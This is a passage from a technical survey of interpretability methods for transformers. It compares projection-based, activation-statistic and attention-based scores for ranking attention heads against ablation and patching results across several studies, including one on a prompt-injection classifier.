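The choice of direction can change the ranking. If the writes of heads A, B and C are treated as changes between two prompts, and the direction is (1, 1, −1) instead of (1, 0, −1), the scores before dividing by the length become 2.8, −0.9 and 3.0. C's score rises from zero to the highest of the three. C does matter in that example, but a head that wrote the same vector would rise just as much even if no later component used what it wrote.

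### Tracing importance back through earlier components

Circuit Fingerprints accounts for indirect effects by scoring edges. For each head, the method calculates how much every earlier component contributes to the queries, keys and values. For the keys of head j, the share that comes from component i is

R(i → j) = wᵢᵀq / Σₖ wₖᵀq, with q = W_K Δk

Here wᵢ is the change in what component i writes between the two prompts, Δk is the difference between two key vectors of head j, and W_K converts Δk back into a direction in the residual stream. The sum runs over everything upstream of j, so the shares add up to one. Saurez and colleagues define Δk in terms of the answer tokens but also state that it comes from the prompts.

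The shares can be negative, and they become very large if the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3.0 and −2.5, the total is 0.5 and their shares are 6 and −5. A small error in the total would change both shares a lot.

The method also needs to know how much the head depends on each of its three inputs. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several players. The players are the query, key and value inputs, and each one can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt. This gives eight combinations, and for each one the program recomputes the head's output and its score. The value for the query is

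φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

where the subscripts of S list the inputs taken from the clean prompt. Suppose a head scores 3 when both its query and its keys are clean, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 1.5 to the query, and the matching formulas give 1.5 to the keys and 0 to the values.

Saurez and colleagues combine these results in a pass from the last layer to the first. Each component starts with its direct score. Each head then passes importance back to earlier components in proportion to their shares of its inputs, weighted by the Shapley values. An MLP layer has only one input, so it needs no Shapley values. For example, a name mover might score 3 and depend only on its query. If an earlier head supplies 60% of the change in that query, the earlier head gains 1.8. The procedure resembles layer-wise relevance propagation.

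The published algorithm seems to contain an error. It includes the later component's importance in the edge score and then multiplies by that importance again when it updates the earlier component. This matters most for components that work against the correct answer. If a head has an importance of −2 and an earlier head supplies half of its input, multiplying once adds −1 to the earlier head's importance, but multiplying twice adds +2. The text describes the edge score as the amount of signal that flows along the edge, which suggests that one multiplication is correct.

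Circuit Fingerprints takes two forward passes on the answer tokens and two on the prompts, plus eight recomputations of every head. EAP needs a similar amount of compute, so avoiding gradients saves little or no compute. Recomputing each head helps when attention is saturated, as the query-key fix does. The method still passes importance linearly between components, so it misses some nonlinear effects.

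### Circuit Fingerprints compared with gradient methods

Saurez and colleagues tested the method on IOI, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They used the two faithfulness measures from the MIB benchmark to compare it with EAP and a version of EAP-IG. The next table shows the results for CMD, where lower is better. GPT-2 small has no result for multiple choice because Saurez and colleagues found no circuit for that task.

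| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Circuit Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
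| Llama-3.2-1B, multiple choice | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| OPT-1.3B, IOI | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B, agreement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| OPT-1.3B, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Circuit Fingerprints did worse than EAP-IG in all 11 comparisons. Against EAP, it did better in one, tied in three and did worse in seven. Most of the gaps are small, and all of these circuits are far better than MIB's random circuits, which had a CMD of about 0.7. Saurez and colleagues say they were not trying to beat the gradient methods, and they attribute part of the gap to their simplifications.

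The results for the other measure, CPR, contain errors. Most values are fractions close to 1, but four of the multiple-choice values are between 92.0 and 95.0, so they are probably percentages. For EAP-IG on IOI in OPT-1.3B, the table gives a CPR of 1.50 and a CMD of 0.00. These can't both be right, because by definition CMD must be at least |1 − CPR|, which is 0.50 here. All other pairs in the table satisfy this rule if we read the four large values as percentages. The 1.50 may be a misprint for 1.00.

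### How much of the hypothesis the results support

These are all tests of faithfulness, so they are weak evidence about the effects of individual components. Saurez and colleagues come closest to checking individual heads in a plot for a single IOI prompt, where their scores and those of EAP-IG both highlight heads in layers 9 to 11. But EAP-IG only estimates effects, so this agreement doesn't establish that their scores match measured effects.

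The comparison also leaves out direct logit attribution. Without it, we can't tell whether the direction from the answer tokens is better than the one the output matrix provides, or how much the edge calculation helps. A simple test would be to run the whole method twice, once with each direction.

To keep the method simple, Saurez and colleagues score components only at the final token position. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated name are known to do so at the second "John", not at the final position. The circuits can still be faithful, because a head selected for its activity at the final position also keeps working at the second "John".

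The "if and only if" in the hypothesis is much stronger than these results support. Almost any component will respond slightly differently to "Paris" and "Rome", including one that only processes spelling, so the hypothesis would put nearly everything in the circuit. It would also exclude components that matter. With a single token, every head gives all its attention to that token, so its queries and keys have no effect. A head that compares names to find a repeat can't do so when there is only one name, even if a start token gives it a second position to attend to.

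The component score also does not directly test the hypothesis that the isolated answer tokens activate the same circuit. It depends on what a component does on the two prompts, and uses the answer tokens only to get a direction. Finding good circuits with this score is therefore evidence that the direction is useful, not evidence for the hypothesis.

Saurez and colleagues also changed activations along these directions in selected heads, using 100 IOI prompts. At full strength, this reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.014 and the logit difference to −4.07, compared with 0.0 and −7.34 for patching. The directions therefore affect the answer, but because the test changed many heads together, it doesn't show whether the method ranked them correctly.

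### Ablating the top-ranked heads in a classifier

A more direct test of a projection score is to rank heads by it and then intervene on the top ones. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) did this with a 12-layer classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. They multiply each head's projection on the difference between the two classes by two weights:

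influence = projection × head's share of its layer × layer's share of all layers

The weights are meant to reduce the score of a head that points in the right direction but contributes little to the residual stream. A head's weight is the closeness of its output r_h to the combined output r, measured as max(‖r‖₁ − ‖r_h − r‖₁, 0), divided by the sum of this measure over all heads in the layer.

The test set had 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. Bouger and colleagues selected six heads that were prominent when the classifier correctly detected an attack and six prominent when it correctly recognised a benign prompt. They repeated the selection using the influence score, the projection alone and the contribution weight alone, and ablated each set.

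| Heads selected on | Criterion | Drop in F1 | Fewer attacks detected | Fewer benign prompts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Projection | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Contribution | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Recognised benign prompts | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Recognised benign prompts | Projection | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
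| Recognised benign prompts | Contribution | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 0.91 before any ablation. A negative number in the last column means the ablated model recognised more benign prompts.

Ablating heads chosen by influence score did the most damage when Bouger and colleagues selected heads on detected attacks, but projection alone did the most when they selected on benign prompts. Even the largest drop, 273 attacks, was under 3% of the total. None of the criteria found heads that the model needed to recognise benign prompts. Ablating the six heads chosen by influence score lost only nine of about 20,000 correct benign labels, and ablating those chosen by projection improved recognition. One possible reason is that the model labels a prompt benign unless it detects signs of an attack.

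Bouger and colleagues conclude that the score identifies heads with a causal role, but their ablation table has no random baseline. Most of the dominant heads were in the last two layers, and ablating six other heads from those layers might have done as much damage. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate for the ablated ones. They acknowledge that projecting the output of early layers onto the final direction can be misleading, because the model may represent information differently in those layers.

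### Projection scores and evidence effects

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found much better agreement between projections and interventions. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct. They measured how the logit difference between these words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They call this change the count effect.

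In Pythia-410M, they scored each of the 384 heads by how much its projection on the answer direction changed between the two counts. In one test, they zeroed the outputs of a set of heads and measured how much of the count effect disappeared. In the other, they replaced the outputs with their averages from the other count and measured how closely this reproduced the effect. Each test has a maximum score of 1.

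Li and colleagues tested 500 sets of heads in each of four symbol orders, comparing the sum of each set's projection scores with the result of intervening on the whole set. The Pearson correlations were 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. These correlations don't show that the scores rank individual heads equally well. In one of the four orders, ablating a single head removed 91% of the count effect, and a head this important can make the correlation across sets high simply because some sets include it and others don't.

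Li and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing heads. Each score in the next table is the ablation score plus the average patching score for both directions, so the maximum is 2.

| Symbol order | Heads selected | Projection | Single-head patching | Size of write | Random, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 0.451 | 0.068 |
| Cs first | 12 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 0.523 | 0.118 |
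| Alternating | 3 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 0.614 | 0.112 |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 0.488 | 0.130 |

Ranking heads by projection did much better than ranking them by the size of their writes, so the direction of the write matters. The random heads did far worse than either ranking, although their scores include only one patching direction.

Projection also did slightly better than exact single-head patching. The table scores each set as a whole, so this doesn't show that projection measures individual effects more accurately. The patching ranking also used only one direction, from the high count to the low one, and included only the 192 heads with the highest projection scores, which left out any important heads in the lower half. The differences are small, and in all but the shuffled order they come from a single fixed pair of prompts.

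The setup also suits the projection score because its interventions are only at the final position. When Li and colleagues ablated the same heads at the symbols' positions instead, they removed at most 6% of the count effect. Other components may process the symbols at those positions, but the projection score can't detect them.

Li and colleagues derive a limit on how much sampling noise can affect the shortlist. Suppose the score differences have noise of size ν, in the sense that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. For N heads and n independent prompt pairs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no head's average is wrong by more than

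η = ν√(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

With 384 heads, 100 pairs, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, η is 0.044. The shortlist is then correct if the absolute scores of the last head included and the first head excluded differ by more than 0.088. The limit grows slowly with the number of components, and would be only about 35% higher for a million sparse features. But it accounts only for noise in the projections. A head that acts entirely through later heads will have a low score however many prompts the researcher uses.

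In their full method, Li and colleagues use projection only for the first stage. They test the top 192 heads individually with ablation and patching, keep the best 48, and add heads one at a time according to how well the whole set works. Compared with projection alone, this raised the patching score by 0.08 to 0.11 in three of the four orders but lowered the ablation score by 0.02 to 0.05. In the other order, with the Bs first, the gain and the loss cancelled out.

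They then checked whether heads selected on the symbol prompts also matter in ordinary language. They selected eight heads using symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Ablating these heads lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on questions about which of two states more reports supported. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the selected heads may help the model write either answer rather than count evidence. Projection scores have this problem in general because they favour heads that write the answer over heads that work it out.

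### Good sets and missed individual heads

A score that selects heads for writing towards the answer has a built-in advantage in ablation tests, because removing those writes lowers the answer's logit whatever role the heads play. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tried to control for this. They studied questions about long texts, where the answer depends on the meaning of one sentence. For example, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write "Yuki", the name of a character.

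The LOCOS score projects what an attention head writes onto the output vector of the correct answer. It adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the other text. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating random heads instead left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402.

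As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores. These heads also contribute strongly to the correct answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the relevant sentence. Ablating them had about as little effect as ablating random heads, so a strong contribution to the answer's logit is not enough to explain the damage. However, the ablation replaces a head's query with an average instead of removing its output. A head that spreads its attention widely may produce almost the same output with an average query, in which case ablating it would have little effect even if that output mattered.

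Gema and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that activation patching ranked highest. The lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B (recall at 10 of 20% and 30%), so a researcher who used the score to choose ten heads to patch would have missed most of those that patching ranked highest. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the LOCOS heads as important collectively rather than individually.

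## Activation statistics, attention patterns and decodable information

Direct logit attribution and Circuit Fingerprints score a component by the direction in which it writes. Other scores ignore that direction and measure how much an activation differs between prompts, whether a classifier can read the answer from it, or how narrowly a head attends. Most of these scores need only forward passes, so they take little compute. But they describe what a component contains, while the effect of ablating or patching it also depends on how later layers use its output.

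### Seven scores and what they leave out

Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a component's corrupted and clean activations, a′ − a, by the gradient g:

(a′ − a)ᵀg = ‖a′ − a‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the difference and the gradient. The size of the clean–corrupted difference, ‖a′ − a‖, is only one of the three factors. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 entries, and a vector in a random direction has a typical |cos θ| of 1/√768, or about 0.04. Two heads whose writes change by the same amount can therefore differ in effect by a factor of nearly 30 if one writes along the gradient and the other in an unrelated direction.

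Li and colleagues found that the size of a head's write was a much worse guide than the write's projection onto the answer direction. But size has one advantage over attribution patching, because a flat region of the metric, such as one caused by saturated attention, doesn't reduce it.

| Score | Formula | It would predict the measured effect if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of difference | ‖a′ − a‖ | later layers were about equally sensitive to every component |
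| Activation variance | mean of ‖a − ā‖² | the variation concerned the task and later layers used it |
| Class separation along u | (uᵀμ₁ − uᵀμ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) | later layers read the direction u, and the signal were large enough to matter |
| Probe accuracy | share of new prompts where the sign of uᵀa + b gives the right label | the same two conditions held |
| Effective dimension | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | components that matter used a typical number of directions |
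| Subspace structure | share of variation or information in each subspace | later layers read the same subspaces |
| Attention entropy | −Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ / ln n | heads that matter attended more narrowly than others |

In the table, ā is the mean activation, μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two classes, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations along u. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activation's covariance matrix, and the wⱼ are a head's attention weights over n positions.

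The variance of a component's activations is half the expected squared difference between its activations on two independent prompts. Variance therefore reflects every way prompts differ, such as topic or length, whereas the difference within a matched pair isolates the detail under study.

Class separation and probe accuracy don't depend on scale. If we multiply a component's activation by 0.001, a refitted probe can separate the classes as well as before, but patching the component has about a thousandth of the effect. Effective dimension doesn't depend on scale either. It is 1 when an activation varies along a single line, which could be true of a head that carries the answer to a yes-or-no question or of one that only detects commas. Normalized attention entropy is 0 for a head that attends to one position, whether that position holds the start token or the correct name, and 1 for a head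 that spreads its attention evenly.

### Combining an unread direction with an inactive one

A component can score high on most of these measures and still have no effect. Suppose its activation has two entries. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but later layers never use it. Later layers add twice the second entry to the logit difference, but that entry is 0 on both prompts.

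| What the researcher patches | Activation after the patch | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole component | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −2 |

The two prompts differ clearly in this component and a probe separates them perfectly, but patching the whole component has no effect. More surprisingly, patching one direction inside the component has a large effect (last row).

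Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain how this happens. Patching along a unit vector v replaces only the activation's projection on v:

a_patched = a + (vᵀa′ − vᵀa)v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the projection is 1/√2 on the clean prompt and −1/√2 on the corrupted one, so it changes by −√2 from clean to corrupted. Multiplying this change by v gives (−1, −1), and adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). Because the first entry varies between the prompts, the patch also moves the second entry to −1, a value it has on neither prompt.

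If v is at an angle φ to the first entry's axis, the second entry changes by

(s′ − s) cos φ sin φ

where s and s′ are the clean and corrupted values of the first entry. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a program that searches for the direction with the largest effect will mix the two entries equally. Probe accuracy can't expose the mixture, since the projection on v separates the two prompts as well as the first entry does.

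Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Their concern applies to patching directions or subspaces. Patching the whole component correctly gives zero effect here.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

To see whether this occurs in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues studied the eighth-layer MLP on IOI. This layer comes after the heads that steer the name movers and before the name movers, and it has no known role in the circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer in the intended way when patched. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names, and the patch was meant to make the model give the wrong name.

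They also searched for a direction in the residual stream after that layer. The next table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it switched which name had the higher logit.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
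| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That part can't affect the model's output by itself, so it contributed only by varying across prompts. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, in which they removed the part that the name movers' query matrices map to zero.

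An MLP layer allows many such combinations. GPT-2 small's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 entries of the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. The matrix can usually also write to any direction in the stream, including directions that a later head reads but this layer does not write to on real prompts. Makelov and colleagues argue informally that such combinations should exist whenever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the stream. They support this by showing that replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices yields an even stronger direction.

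They saw a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions in single MLP layers that changed the model's answer when patched. Patching the whole MLP activation, or the directions without their disconnected parts, had a negligible effect. They also proved that each such patch is equivalent to a small edit to the layer's weights. This could explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

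This is an illusion only if the researcher infers from the patch that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts. The patch does change the answer, so the direction may still be useful for controlling the model.

The criterion also covers cases that few researchers would call illusions. Suppose two neurons both output x, and later layers add one and subtract the other. Patching the first neuron alone changes the output, so it would be natural to say that this neuron contributes to the answer and the other cancels it. The later layers depend only on the difference between the neurons, which is always zero, and not on their sum, which varies. The first neuron's direction is an equal mixture of the two, so it meets the definition exactly. Removing its disconnected part, the sum, would also remove the effect. A failed test can therefore mean that two real contributions cancel, and a researcher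 needs other evidence, such as the result with random weights, to distinguish this case from an illusion.

For subspace patching, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier component's signal can't bypass the patch through a skip connection. They also recommend checking how a direction produces its effect. Their results suggest that the problem is worst when the search overfits a small dataset.

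### Finding subspaces without using the answer

A search that never uses the model's answer can't select a direction for its effect on that answer. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream in this way. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), rotates the activations and splits the rotated entries into groups, each of which is a subspace. It chooses the rotation R that minimises

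(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, its nearest neighbour in subspace s)

where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n that lies in subspace s, and N is the number of activations.

The method assumes that a model represents mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the different words that could have come before the current one, in the same subspace. If a subspace holds only one such variable, its activations lie on a few lines, and each activation has a close neighbour. If it mixes parts of two variables, the activations spread over many combinations, and the distances between nearest neighbours grow. The method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges pairs that still share a lot of information.

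Huang and Hahn tested the result on known circuits in GPT-2 small. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token or the position of the repeated name, and patched each subspace separately. If a subspace corresponds to that information, patching it should produce almost all of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when a single subspace has all of the effect.

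| How they chose the subspaces | Mean Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, largest variance in the smallest subspace | 0.38 |
| Principal components, largest variance in the largest subspace | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.21 |

The means cover five pieces of information, with effects measured unadjusted, per dimension, and per unit of variance. Principal components, which are directions ordered by variance, concentrated the effect much less than NDM did. Clusters of sparse features had a higher Gini coefficient than NDM on unadjusted effects for two of the five pieces of information, both about the repeated name in layer 8 (0.73 against 0.63, and 0.74 against 0.50).

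These are direct comparisons with patching effects, but they test whether a subspace is a good unit to patch. The partition alone doesn't rank the subspaces, so a researcher still has to patch them to find out which one matters for a task.

### Pruning heads before path patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used the size of the clean–corrupted difference to shorten an actual search. Accelerated Path Patching (APP) discards heads with low scores and then runs path patching on the rest. It adapts FLAP, an existing method for making models smaller, which ranks heads by their weights and activation statistics. The new version scores a weight as

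S = |W| · ‖X_clean − X_corr‖₂

where W is the weight and the X terms are the activations it multiplies on the two sets of prompts. The program uses these values to rank whole heads. The weight adds some information about how strongly the component passes the difference on, but the absolute value discards its direction, and the score contains nothing about later layers.

The appendix describes a different calculation, which scores each head separately on the clean and corrupted prompts and then subtracts one score from the other. The two calculations can give different results. If an activation changes from 1 to −1, the activations differ by 2, but the difference between the scores would be zero because the activations are equal in size.

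Andersen and colleagues compared both rankings with automated path patching in GPT-2 small. They pruned heads in order of score and recorded what share of all heads they had removed by the time half of the heads selected by path patching were gone. If heads were pruned in random order, this share would be about 50%.

| Task | Original FLAP | With clean–corrupted difference |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 92% | 90% |
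| Year task | 88% | 92% |
| Gendered pronouns | 70% | 81% |
| Induction | 81% | 87% |
| Python documentation | 74% | 79% |

Both rankings did far better than chance, and using the difference helped on every task except IOI. On IOI, the top tenth of heads (about 14) still included about half of the 21 heads that path patching selected.

APP keeps every head that either ranking selects, because some important heads, such as one that always attends to the previous token, behave similarly on both prompts. It chooses how much to prune for each ranking by looking for sharp drops in the circuit's performance.

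Across five tasks and four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the combined rankings removed 56% to 74% of the heads. The mean of the 20 results is 65%, but the abstract gives the minimum, 56%, as the average. The remaining heads included about 78% of those that path patching selected in the full model, compared with an expected 35% for a random set of the same size.

After pruning, path patching took 59% to 93% less computation. The saving can be larger than the share of heads removed because path patching tests pairs of senders and receivers. If pruning leaves 35% of the senders and 35% of the receivers, about 12% of the pairs remain.

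The final circuits contained 64% of the heads that path patching found without pruning. The pruning step can directly account for only part of this loss. Path patching may never test heads that act through a pruned receiver, and pruning changes the mean and standard deviation of the measured effects, which path patching uses to set its threshold. The circuits recovered 70% of the full model's logit difference on average, compared with 76% without pruning.

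The loss was much larger in some cases. For IOI in GPT-2 small, APP found 18 of the 21 heads. For the same task in GPT-2 Large, it found fewer than half of 193 heads, and the share of the logit difference recovered fell from 93% to 68%.

These percentages measure agreement with a selected list, not how well the scores predict the size of each effect. The list depends on the thresholds, and on IOI in GPT-2 small, 16 combinations of thresholds gave circuits of 13 to 115 heads. A head that APP lost may have only barely met path patching's threshold.

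### Concentrated attention in TabPFN

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, compared attention entropy with ablation. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that receives a table of labelled examples and predicts the value for a new row. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that move information between the columns of a row. The study used two artificial tasks, whose targets were ab + c and the square of the sum of 50 numbers.

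At layer 0, heads 0 and 2 both attended narrowly, with almost the same normalised entropy (0.22 for head 0 and 0.22 to 0.24 for head 2). Ablating head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations on the first task, about five times as much as ablating any other head at any layer. Ablating head 0 had almost no effect.

Entropy also didn't predict the layer where ablating head 2 had the largest effect. Of the five layers for which Gupta and colleagues report entropy, head 2 had its lowest entropy at layer 6 on both tasks, but ablating it had the largest effect at layer 0 on the first task and layer 16 on the second. The patching results matched entropy better on the first task, where restoring head 2 had its largest effect at layer 6. But head 0 had an equally large patching effect at layer 13, even though it attended broadly at most layers.

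This is a counterexample to relying on concentrated attention, but it covers only three heads per layer and two artificial tasks, so it can't show how well entropy would rank the heads of a language model.

### Heads ranked as regulatory in Geneformer

Attention patterns can also suggest what a head does. Geneformer is a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and some biologists take strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked all of its 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then ablated groups of them.

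The outcome was how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that an affected gene scores higher than an unaffected one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Ablated heads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 regulatory | 0.704 |
| Top 10 regulatory | 0.704 |
| Top 20 regulatory | 0.703 |
| Top 50 regulatory | 0.701 |
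| 20 random | 0.697 |

The drop for random heads was statistically significant, but none of the drops for the regulatory heads were. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. However, the drop for random heads was only 0.007, or about 3% of the model's advantage over guessing.

The layers of the ablated heads may explain the difference. The baseline of 0.704 matches the AUROC for attention in layer 13, so the outcome was probably calculated from that layer. If so, ablating a head in a later layer can't change it. Ablating all 18 heads in layer 14 did leave the AUROC at exactly 0.704, as did removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Agreement with the database was best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably too late to affect the outcome, while about 14 of 20 random heads would be in layers 0 to 12, early enough to affect it. Random heads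 from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

The result also depends on the metric. Ablating the regulatory heads changed the model's output logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov uses this to show that the interventions worked, but it also means that the ranking found heads with large effects on the output, even though those heads did not have large effects on this particular use of the attention weights.

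### Readable information in heads chosen by ablation

A probe can succeed because a head has computed something or because the information was already in the prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how much can be inferred about a head's role from a successful probe. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. For each model and kind of prompt, Quirke zeroed heads to find up to five whose removal harmed performance on that kind more than on the others.

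Linear probes on the selected heads then identified the kind of prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy. But Quirke chose the heads by ablation before training the probes, so this can't show whether probe accuracy would have found them. To test that, a researcher would need to probe every head and compare the accuracies with the measured effects. The studies of APP, TabPFN and Geneformer don't make this comparison for probes either, nor do they test class separation, effective dimension or variance alone against individual effects.

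In a more demanding test, Quirke checked whether a head's activation carries an operation that works in another prompt. One example is head 0 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B, the leading head for time calculations. Restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying from a prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.338. The activation therefore seems to carry general context rather than addition specifically, which is plausible because a first-layer head can read only the token embeddings.

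Quirke ran the full version of this test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and no head showed a clean transfer of the operation.

Another experiment is closer to the two-direction example. In expressions such as (a ± b) × c, a direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction. Adding this direction to the stream never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way, so the 95% confidence interval for each success rate extends up to 10.9%. The evidence is weaker for one of the two ways, because the intervention had almost no effect at the strength used.

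In another setting, adding a direction taken from worked examples raised Qwen's success on an ambiguous comparison prompt from 27% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different operation. The failures therefore don't rule out a transferable signal elsewhere in the model, but they do show that adding a readable direction doesn't necessarily change the answer.

### Content, abstraction and random heads

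In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether heads with a large effect on one contrast also matter for a different outcome. They ranked the heads by exact patching, so their study doesn't test a score that takes little compute.

Studdiford and Lupyan patched every head with its activation from slightly altered prompts about everyday situations. In "The painting is North of Ali", replacing "painting" with "mountain" should not affect the correct answer, but replacing "North" with "South" should. Heads that responded more to the first kind of change counted as content-sensitive, and those that responded more to the second kind as abstraction-sensitive. They then zeroed the top heads of each type and measured how closely Gemma-4-12B's answers still followed those of human participants.

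Ablating content-sensitive heads reduced this agreement much more than ablating random heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan report that ablating abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than ablating random ones, although the regression coefficients for these two groups are almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.21 above the content-sensitive heads. Content-sensitive heads also predicted damage better than random heads across 15 models.

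The random heads here also came from the whole model instead of the layers of the selected heads. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and zeroing an early head changes the input to more of the model, so part of the difference between the two types may come from their position. Agreement with people also differs from accuracy, because a model that stops making human-like mistakes agrees with people less. A large patching effect on the answer therefore doesn't guarantee a large ablation effect on another metric, even when the researcher measures both exactly.

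## Spending a limited number of exact patches

Once every target has an estimated effect, the researcher must choose which B to patch exactly, and the best choice depends on the purpose. In a search for the most important components, a wrong estimate matters only if it makes the researcher skip one of them. When the purpose is to measure how much every component contributes, errors on the thousands of untested targets matter too, so it can be worth using some of the patches to learn how to correct those estimates.

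### Patching the largest estimates first

The simplest strategy is to sort the targets by absolute estimate and patch them from the top down. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. They judge an estimation method by how many forward passes it takes to find the K targets with the largest measured effects:

cost(K) = passes for the estimates + r(K)

where r(K) is the position in the ranking at which the last of those K targets appears.

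Underestimating a single head can add to the compute a search needs. On IOI, attribution patching placed 19 of GPT-2's 20 most important heads in its top 20 but ranked the other, head 4.11, 27th. Finding all 20 therefore takes 27 patches, and the estimates take about as much compute as four forward passes, for a total of 31 forward passes. That is 1.55 times the 20 that a researcher who knew the true order would need. Finding 19 of the 20 heads takes at most 24 forward passes, including the estimates.

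Kramár and colleagues compare methods over all values of K by taking a geometric mean of the relative cost, weighting each K by 1/K. Values of K from 1 to 10 then count about as much as values from 10 to 100.

### Patching targets in groups

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with three gradient-free methods that patch many targets at once. All three assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

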